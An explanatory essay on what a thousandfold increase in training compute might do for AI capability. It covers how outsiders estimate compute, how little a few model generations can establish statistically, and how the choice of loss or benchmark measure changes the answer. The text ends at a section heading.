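# Inferring What More Compute Will Do for AI from a Few Model Generations

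## The question and the evidence on hand

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. In December 2026 Our World in Data, a site that publishes data on long-run trends, estimated that the training compute of notable AI models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Models became far more capable over the same years, and many people in the field expect more compute to bring further gains.

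By around 2030, a company may be able to train a model with a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. How much more capable would that make it? There is little evidence from which to answer. Few frontier models (those among the most capable when released) have used far more compute than their predecessors, and each of these also differed from its predecessor in data, algorithms and later training.

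### What happens during training

A language model such as GPT-4 gets its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

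Pretraining used to take nearly all the training compute. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, puts the usual ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at 100 to 1 until about September 2024, when researchers found ways to get useful gains from much more post-training.

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. For each token in a text, the model has assigned some probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

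L = −(1/n) Σ log p(token *i* | all the tokens before it)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and a lower loss is better.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or capability to compute, model size or amount of data. In a common form, loss falls with compute *C* as L(C) = E + A·C^(−b), where *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable, and *A* and *b* come from fitting the curve to a set of trained models. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. With an illustrative *b* of 0.05, a tenfold increase removes 11% of that loss and a thousandfold increase removes 29%. Each curve applies to one training recipe, which is a choice of architecture, optimizer, data and settings, and a better recipe has a different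 curve.

Training methods improve, so the same result takes fewer operations each year. Researchers combine this gain with growth in physical compute by measuring effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow supposes that efficiency grows fourfold a year. On that assumption, a training run in early 2025 has sixteen times the effective compute of a run of the same physical size in early 2023.

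### OpenAI's generations

OpenAI's numbered GPT models are the usual reference series for what a large increase in compute does.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple over the model before | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 4 × 10²¹ | – | Estimated |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | about 75 | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
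| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores; 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ from hardware | about 3; about 6–27 | Estimated; the methods disagree |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | below 1 | Judgement of Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | unknown over GPT-5; about 2–15 over GPT-4.5 | Estimated by Epoch AI, via Our World in Data |

Compute rose by a factor of more than 200,000 from GPT-2 to Astra, but that increase provides only a few steps to learn from. OpenAI had completed two steps of around 70-fold by March 2023. The increase since then, from GPT-4 to Astra, amounts to one more step of about 45-fold, spread over several releases. A thousandfold increase is much larger than any of these steps.

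GPT-5 also breaks the pattern. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had previously increased compute roughly a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted to scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, so anyone who inferred the effect of compute from these two models alone would wrongly conclude that less compute makes a better model.

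### How outsiders estimate compute

OpenAI stopped publishing compute totals after GPT-3. The company has said that Astra's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The total also depends on how long the run lasted and what share of their peak speed the chips reached, which the statement leaves out. If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, 100,000 of them at 40% of peak speed would need about 110 days to reach the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is plausible, but a run half as long on twice as many chips would fit it equally well.

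Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out how the organization fills such gaps. When it knows a model's size and the amount of training data, it counts operations. For a standard language model the rule is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the figure Meta gave in its paper.

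For secretive developers, Epoch AI more often has to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, typically 30–50%. GPT-4 is an example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that point to around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a utilization of one third gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An older copy of Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, gives that estimate a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, one of only two big steps, could therefore have been anything from 27-fold to almost 150-fold.

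When even hardware details are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably used. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A more serious problem here is that the method assumes a relationship between compute and performance, which is what we are trying to infer. Epoch AI itself warns against using these estimates in analyses of benchmark scores against compute.

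One of them is the lower number for GPT-4.5, which comes from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and would mean that GPT-4.5 used only three times as much training compute as GPT-4. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI said that it had better evidence on GPT-4.5's cluster than on its FLOP, and gave ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, those inputs imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 at launch cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, which suggests a far bigger model and so also supports a higher estimate. The hardware range deserves more trust. The choice matters because a modest improvement looks normal after a threefold increase in compute but disappointing after a 27-fold one.

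Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. On Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page, which republishes them, "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no compute estimate. Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models, so data is scarcest for the models from which an extrapolation has to start.

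Even a perfect figure would cover only part of the compute a developer uses, because Epoch AI counts the final training run and leaves out the experiments that preceded it. Epoch AI also notes that if a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's training. Chips also run faster on less precise number formats, and Epoch AI does not adjust for the difference.

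### Where the thousandfold comes from

The thousandfold figure comes from hardware projections. In mid-2025 Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, compared the largest training systems of successive years by their combined peak speed. The 2022 system had about 24,000 A100s and could perform 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. By 2024 the largest had 100,000 H100s and reached 10²⁰, and Nesov expected 10²¹ in 2026 from a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 newer chips. One more step of the same size gives 1.2 × 10²² in 2028, or perhaps 2.5 × 10²² by 2030 if the step takes longer. Measured against the 2022 figure, that is a 1,700-fold to 3,500-fold increase over the original GPT-4. The increase would double if developers also move to a less precise number format.

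Other evidence on data centers is broadly consistent with this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. A single run using the whole site would pass a thousand times GPT-4's training compute in about four and a half months.

These figures show what a whole system could do, but developers do not devote a whole system to one model for months, because they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Nesov's 2026 system, at 40% utilization, would deliver about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, and the estimate for Astra is less than a third of that. The hardware for a thousandfold run may well exist some time before anyone does the run.

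Growth rates also give an estimate of the timing. If compute multiplies by *g* each year, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 ÷ ln *g* years. At 4.3-fold a year, that is 4.7 years, which would be late 2027 counting from GPT-4's release. At 2.5-fold, it is 7.5 years, or autumn 2030.

The slower rate is worth taking seriously because training runs cannot keep lengthening at their recent pace for many years. Epoch AI split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, into three parts: developers used 1.7 times as many chips each year, the chips were 1.4 times as fast, and training runs lasted 1.5 times as long. At that pace, a run that already takes months would soon take years. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year.

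Estimates imply that the compute used for OpenAI's flagship models grew about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra. A thousand times GPT-4's compute is about 22 times Astra's. Starting from Astra, compute would reach that level in late 2028 if it grew 4.3-fold a year, or in early 2030 if it grew 2.5-fold.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

"What will a thousand times more compute do?" can mean two things. The first is how a model would differ if developers kept the same recipe and increased only the training compute by a factor of a thousand. The second is how capable models will be by the time developers have a thousand times more compute, when data and methods will have improved as well.

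The answers could differ greatly. Suppose efficiency improves fourfold a year, as tmychow assumes. Over the 4.7 years that a thousandfold increase in physical compute takes at the faster growth rate, better methods would contribute another factor of about 700, and effective compute would rise about 700,000-fold. If the hardware takes 7.5 years instead, methods contribute a factor of about 35,000, and the total is even higher because researchers have had longer to work. The fourfold rate may be far off, but if the true rate is close to it, a forecast based only on growth in physical compute leaves out half or more of the expected change, measured in orders of magnitude.

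The opposite mistake, which is at least as common, is to credit the enormous gain between GPT-4 and Astra to the 45-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so comparing the two models measures the combined effect of all of these. The comparison is decent evidence of how fast AI is improving overall, but it probably overstates the effect of compute, by an amount that nobody can determine from these two models alone.

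Which question matters depends on the decision. A government that wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2030 needs to answer the second question. A company choosing between a larger training run and more research on its recipe needs to answer the first, as does anyone asking how much a chip shortage would slow progress.

The effects of compute and better methods can't be fully separated, even in principle. A larger run with the same recipe needs more text of the same quality, which developers may not be able to find. Developers also use compute to run the experiments that produce better recipes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. Some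 of what looks like progress in methods therefore comes from compute that isn't counted in any model's training total.

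## How much a few data points can establish

Even if compute were the only thing that had changed from one OpenAI generation to the next, a forecast based on those few models would be very uncertain, because it would extend a line through two or three points far past the last one.

### Fitting a straight line

A graph can plot some score for capability against training compute, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the graph has only two models, a straight line can always pass exactly through both, because a line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. The line fits just as well if the true relationship is a curve or if one of the two scores was a fluke, and there are no other data points to test it with.

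A third model can miss the line. The distances by which the fitted models miss it are the residuals, and they are the only evidence in the data of how far a future model might land from the forecast. For a straight-line fit, the standard error of a prediction is

s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

where

- *n* is the number of models in the fit;
- *x₀* is the compute of the future model, in orders of magnitude;
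- *x̄* is the average compute of the fitted models, on the same scale;
- *Sxx* is the sum of the squared distances between each fitted model's compute and that average;
- *s* is the residual standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical miss. To get it, square the residuals, add them up, divide by n − 2 and take the square root.

Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope, which matters more as the forecast gets farther from the data. With two models, the residuals and n − 2 are all zero, so *s* is undefined.

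A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which accounts for *s* being estimated from few residuals. The multiplier is 12.7 with three models and 4.3 with four, and it approaches 1.96 as the sample grows.

Suppose three models are one order of magnitude apart, at 0, 1 and 2 on the horizontal axis, and we want to predict a model at 5, three orders of magnitude beyond the last. Then x̄ is 1, Sxx is 2, and the square root in the prediction interval is √(1 + 1/3 + 16/2), or 3.06. The 95% half-width is 38.8 residual standard deviations. Adding a fourth model at 3 and moving the forecast to 6, still three orders of magnitude beyond the last model, reduces the half-width to 9.9.

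| Models in the fit | Square root | Multiplier | 95% half-width, in residual standard deviations | Half-width if the true scatter were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.10 | none | undefined | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 12.7 | 38.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 4.30 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 3.18 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 2.31 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

A line can fit three models' scores very closely and still give a very imprecise prediction. Suppose the models score 0, 10 and 18 points. The best straight line rises 9 points per tenfold increase in compute and is within 0.7 points of each score, and *s* is 0.8. The line predicts that a thousandfold increase will add about 27 points to the last model's score, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 59.

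OpenAI's generations are further apart than this, which makes the extrapolation more precise. With GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at their estimated compute, the half-width for a model with a thousand times GPT-4's compute is about 28 residual standard deviations. Adding GPT-6 Astra as a fourth point would cut it to 6.4, but the slope would then reflect Astra's newer methods as well as its compute.

The intervals also depend on assumptions. The true relationship must be a straight line that continues for another three orders of magnitude. The models' deviations from that line must be independent, normally distributed, and equally large on average at every scale. Each model's compute must be known exactly, and the models must be a fair sample of what developers trained. None of these assumptions is safe for frontier models, and when one fails, the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula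 gives.

### Choosing the wrong curve

In the example, two tenfold increases in compute added 10 and then 8 points. The drop could be noise around a constant gain or the start of a slowdown. If the gain is constant at the average of 9 points, a further thousandfold increase adds 27. If each gain is a fifth smaller than the one before, the next three are 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 points, for a total of 15.6. The gap between the forecasts widens with more compute, because the shrinking gains can never add more than 32 further points.

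Shrinking gains are expected under the usual scaling law, in which each improvement in loss is a fixed fraction of the one before. The law has three adjustable numbers (*E*, *A* and *b*), so three models determine it exactly and leave no data to test it with, just as two models do for a straight line.

The shrinking-gains forecast is also much more sensitive to error. If the second gain was really 6 or 10 points instead of 8, the constant-gains forecast moves only to 24 or 30 points. With a second gain of 6, each gain is 40% smaller than the last, and the shrinking-gains forecast falls to 7 points. With a second gain of 10, gains are not shrinking, and the forecast is 30.

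A one-point error in the middle model's score is almost as bad, because it raises one gain and lowers the other. Gains of 9 and 9 give a forecast of 27 more points, while gains of 11 and 7 give a forecast of 9. Errors of this size are common. If a model gets half the questions right on a 500-question test, its score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Gains also shrink as scores approach the test's maximum, whatever happens to the underlying ability.

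Small increases in compute are even less informative. A thousandfold increase is about five successive fourfold increases, so a 2-point error in the estimated gain from one fourfold increase becomes a 10-point error in the forecast. If a model has a few times more compute than its predecessor and is only slightly better, that is weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase would do.

Real curves may also change shape. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reviewed the research on fitting them in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026). According to 机器之心's translation, *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), her review covers a study by Hestness and colleagues (2017) that divided a typical learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a model barely beats guessing. In the middle region, error falls as a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.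 Error then flattens out at a level set by factors such as noise in the data. It would be hard to predict from three models in the middle region where that region ends.

### Fits with many more models

Developers can get more data points cheaply by training many small models. They still have to extrapolate a long way, and the further they extrapolate, the more a small error in the fit throws off the prediction.

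Weng built an interactive simulation of this. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the amount of noise in them and the range of models in the fit. They can then see small changes produce completely different curves and forecasts.

The scaling law suggests why. With an exponent *b* of 0.05, a model whose loss is 0.3 above the floor would improve by only about 0.03 with ten times more compute. Rounding losses to one decimal place could hide that improvement entirely. If the true exponent were 0.06, a 316-fold increase in compute would achieve what requires a 1,000-fold increase on the fitted curve.

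The best-known dispute over scaling laws was partly of this kind. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on about 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in the Chinchilla paper, concluded that size and data should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2-fold each. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 166 times as large and Chinchilla's about 32 times. DeepTech深科技 attributes the disagreement mainly to Kaplan's team using smaller models and not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up a large share of a small model.

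Hoffmann's team tested its rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla consistently performed better.

Even the Chinchilla paper contained a faulty fit. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce one of its three methods and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The program minimized the average error instead of the sum, which made the numbers small enough to meet its stopping condition before the fit was finished. Rounding the published values to two significant digits added further error. Together, these problems noticeably shifted the recommended balance of model size and data.

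Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found much the same across the field in *(Mis)Fitting*. Papers differ in the equation they fit, how they train the models and how they search for the best fit, and any of these choices can change the conclusion. Researchers have enough data to work out better methods. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* bases its recommendations on more than 1,000 scaling laws fitted to 485 published models.

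A large sample also lets researchers set some models aside to test their predictions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026 to estimate how high a model can score with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of its time. They fitted their curves to earlier generations and checked them against later ones. Researchers with only two frontier models can't run this check, because they need both to fit a line.

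### Errors, shared causes and missing runs

The compute figures so far have been exact, but those for frontier models are mostly estimates. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could have been anything from 27-fold to almost 150-fold. If GPT-4 gained 20 points on some test, a 27-fold increase would mean 14 points per order of magnitude, which predicts 42 more points from a further thousandfold increase. A 150-fold increase would predict only 28. Estimates of GPT-4.5's compute range from 3 to 27 times GPT-4's, so its gain per order of magnitude is uncertain by a factor of three, even if GPT-4 is the right model to compare it with.

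Random errors in compute estimates also systematically flatten the fitted line, because they spread the points out horizontally. Suppose that true compute in a large sample has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth 90% of the time. The fitted slope will then be about 27% too low. With only two or three models, the slope could come out too low or too high.

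The formula also treats each model as a separate experiment, but the same people build a lab's successive models, often with much of the same data and code. A developer may even train one model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. A researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, the two models are not independent evidence.

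A constant advantage, such as unusually good data in every generation, raises all of a lab's scores equally and doesn't change the slope, but steady improvement in methods makes the slope too steep. If better methods add 4 points with every tenfold increase in compute and the compute itself adds 5, the models will lie on a straight line that rises 9 points per tenfold increase. The residuals are all zero, so the formula's interval has no width, even though the estimated effect of compute is almost double the true one.

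Unreleased models can also bias the trend that outsiders see. A developer that trains a large model and finds it disappointing may shelve it, or release it under a name that makes people less likely to compare it with the last generation. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and developers release only models that gain at least 5. They would shelve more than a third of their runs. The released models would gain 7.8 points on average, and someone extrapolating from them would predict 23 points from a thousandfold increase instead of 18. The prediction could also be too low, if a developer kept an especially good model for its own use. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such runs there have been, so outsiders can't reliably correct for them.

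### GPT-5 against Grok 4

An example from the same Epoch AI newsletter article shows how badly a single pair of models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that gap measured software progress (better algorithms and data, which lower the compute needed for a given capability), the compute needed would have fallen fivefold in one month. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The researcher who wrote the article guesses that the real factor is around 10 a year.

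The calculation treats any difference between two companies' methods as one month of progress and compounds it twelve times. If the two releases had been a year apart, the same fivefold saving would have looked unremarkable. Errors in the compute estimates compound as well. If Grok 4 really used three times as much compute as GPT-5 rather than five, the answer drops from 244 million to about 530,000, which is just as absurd.

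The Epoch AI researcher treats such results as outliers and pays more attention to the median of many comparisons. That is sensible, but it still assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given date. An earlier and more elaborate statistical estimate by the same researcher made the same assumption. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress might be as low as one-ninth of that estimate.

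### What prior knowledge adds

Forecasters can supplement data from frontier models with a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the data and how confident they are. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the data by giving more weight to the possibilities that predicted the data well. With plenty of data, people with different priors reach similar conclusions, but two or three data points may hardly change their views.

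Knowing the amount of scatter would cut the half-width for three models from 38.8 standard deviations to 6.0, and would give an interval even for two models (last column of the table above). A developer could measure some of the scatter by training the same small model several times with different random starting values. But that would capture only the scatter from chance in training, and differences between successive frontier recipes probably add much more.

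Researchers might also be able to estimate the slope from small models. Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture moved the error curve up or down but hardly affected its exponent, which seemed to depend on the task. If that held generally, researchers could measure the exponent on small models and use frontier models only to fix the height of the curve. It doesn't always hold, however. Epoch AI discusses a later experiment in which loss fell more steeply with compute for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, than for LSTMs, an older type of network.

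*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) builds the prior into a neural network by training it on simulated learning curves drawn from a specially designed prior. Given a few real results from small models, the network extends the curve and estimates the uncertainty. On many real scaling curves, its uncertainty estimates were better than those of similar networks without the special prior and those of standard Bayesian sampling methods. This is good evidence that a well-chosen prior helps when the real curve resembles the simulated ones, but it is uncertain whether the curve would still resemble them for a frontier model with a thousand times more compute.

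The example with gains of 10 and 8 points shows how much the prior matters. One hypothesis is that every tenfold step gains 9 points. Another is that the steps gain 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, each a fifth less than the last. If the measured gains have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the data are exp(−0.25), or 0.78, times as likely under constant gains as under shrinking gains, which is almost no evidence either way.

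| Belief in constant gains before the data | Belief after the data | Average forecast for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 25.6 points |
| 50% | 44% | 20.6 points |
| 10% | 8% | 16.5 points |

The forecasts differ by 9 points, and almost all of that difference comes from the priors. The priors alone would have given forecasts of 25.9, 21.3 and 16.8. Anyone who publishes a forecast from so few models should state the prior, or at least give the forecast under several priors.

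More tenfold increases in compute would eventually settle the question. If the next one gained exactly 9 points, the result would favor constant gains by a factor of only 2.3. Three such gains in a row would raise that factor to about 300, but observing them would require training the model with a thousand times the compute.

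## How the choice of capability measure changes the answer

The examples so far have measured capability in points on an unnamed test, but a real forecaster has to choose a test and a scale. That choice can determine whether progress looks fast, slow or negative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 19 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 6 points higher on the company's overall index. But on GDPval-AA, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, Astra's rating was about 45 points lower.

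### Loss

Loss has the closest mathematical relationship to compute. The scaling law given earlier treats loss as a function of compute alone. The Chinchilla paper used a more detailed form, with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where

- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens;
- *E* is the irreducible loss, the same floor as in the earlier formula;
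- *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are the other fitted numbers, all positive.

The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β, the extra loss from limited data. A developer has to increase both N and D, because a model of fixed size can't get its loss below E + A/N^α however much text it trains on.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so 100 times the compute can train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If *α* and *β* are both 0.3, each term then halves, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Halving the reducible loss again takes another factor of 100, or 10,000 times the original compute, and a third halving takes a million times. Each equal proportional cut in reducible loss multiplies the required compute by the same factor. If *α* and *β* are both 0.1, which corresponds to the exponent of 0.05 on compute used earlier, even the first halving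 takes about a million times the compute.

The same improvement can look tiny or huge depending on the measure. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, of which 1.7 is irreducible, and an exponent on compute of 0.05. A thousandfold increase in compute lowers its loss to 1.91, which cuts total loss by 4% and reducible loss by 29%. It also makes the model's probability for a typical 1,000-token passage about 10³⁸ times higher, because the small gains on each token multiply.

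Losses are comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and divide it into tokens the same way. Developers rarely publish losses for frontier models, although OpenAI and Anthropic released some series in late 2026. A base model's loss also doesn't reflect the capabilities added by post-training.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the returns to compute are very poor. On a graph in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast.

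Ord makes a similar point about practical tests. OpenAI plotted the accuracy of its reasoning model o1 on a mathematics contest against compute on a logarithmic scale and got a straight line, so each equal gain took several times more compute than the last. The leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were obvious to users, but each took about 70 times more compute. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are proof of predictable but poor scaling.

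One weakness of the argument is that it measures progress by total loss, which may include an irreducible part that more compute can't remove. If that part is 1.7, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3. Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve flattens on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. An irreducible term would cause that flattening even if reducible loss kept falling at a steady rate. Still, a 29% cut in reducible loss for a thousand times the compute isn't impressive.

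The more important reply is that small falls in loss can bring large practical gains. Ord accepts that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that financial returns might even grow faster than spending.

A small fall in loss could accompany a large gain in capability. One possible reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, including many easy ones, while a few tokens may decide whether an argument or a program is correct. If 1% of tokens are decisive and the loss on them falls from 2 to 1, the average falls by only 0.01, but the model's typical probability of predicting each of them correctly rises from 14% to 37%.

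Errors also compound over long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will complete a 69-step task about half the time. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. Neither example proves that a thousandfold increase in compute would be worthwhile, since that depends on how quickly added compute reduces the important errors. Ord's argument is strong evidence that technical progress takes increasing amounts of compute, but much weaker evidence about how useful the resulting models will be.

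### Accuracy on a benchmark

Benchmark accuracy, the percentage of a test's questions that a model gets right, is closer to what users care about. GPQA Diamond, a well-known example, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, so random guessing scores 25%. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access get 34%.

In early 2025, Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that level, most models scored little better than guessing, and some scored lower because they put their answers in the wrong format. Someone who tested only those models might have concluded that compute made no difference. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points per tenfold increase, though the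 trend was noisier.

Suppose a model scores 80% on GPQA Diamond. Adding 12 points for each of three tenfold increases gives 116%, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve avoids this. The simplest is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·x))

where *x* is compute in orders of magnitude from the point at which the model scores 50%. The curve is steepest there, with a slope of k/4, so a slope of 12 points per order of magnitude requires a *k* of 0.48. A score of 80% corresponds to k·x = ln 4, or 1.39. A thousandfold increase adds 3 × 0.48, for a total of 2.83, and the predicted score is about 94%. If the curve starts from the guessing rate of 25% instead of zero, with the same slope at its midpoint, the answer is 96%.

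On the simple curve, each of the three tenfold increases in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6, and together they cut the number of wrong answers by 72%. The same increases add 6.6, 4.7 and 3.1 percentage points to accuracy, which looks like a slowdown. Someone who uses only models near the middle of the curve could easily mistake it for a straight line.

Current models have reached the top of this curve. Astra ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. In Epoch AI's data, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%. Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, so the 12-point trend would have predicted 53%. Much of the remaining gain must have come from something other than the amount of training compute. The 12 points may also include gains from other sources, because Epoch AI found that newer models beat older ones trained with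 the same compute. Epoch AI also excluded many of the best models, including o1, from its trend because it lacked compute estimates for them.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* gives one tester's scores for four OpenAI models: 30.6% for GPT-3.5, 50.3% for GPT-4o, 85.6% for GPT-5 and 95.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Step | Gain in percentage points | Factor by which errors fell | Factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose |
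|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 20 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

In percentage points, the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is less than a third of the gain from the step before it, but the two steps cut errors by nearly the same proportion. The proportional cut in errors is arguably more relevant to someone who has to check a model's work, while percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more questions it will get right.

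### How testers replace saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer reliably show which is better. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 96% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, by one point, or two questions.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Testers then replace them with harder ones. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Version 4.0 of the index had already removed three other popular tests, VentureBeat reported.

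The index's scale changes when its tests change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that top models scored 73 before version 4.0 and 50 after it. GPT-5.2 was the model that scored 50. After further revisions to the index, Astra tied for first place in September 2026 with 53. Astra took a harder test than GPT-5.2 did, so the three-point difference understates how much OpenAI's best model improved.

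A harder test may not last long either, and its results depend on how testers run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The test is saturated under the second setup, but can still measure large improvements under the first.

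This turnover in tests makes distant generations hard to compare. A test that was difficult for GPT-3 is too easy for GPT-5, and GPT-3 would score little better than chance on many of the tests that challenge GPT-5. Researchers therefore need some way to connect old tests to new ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

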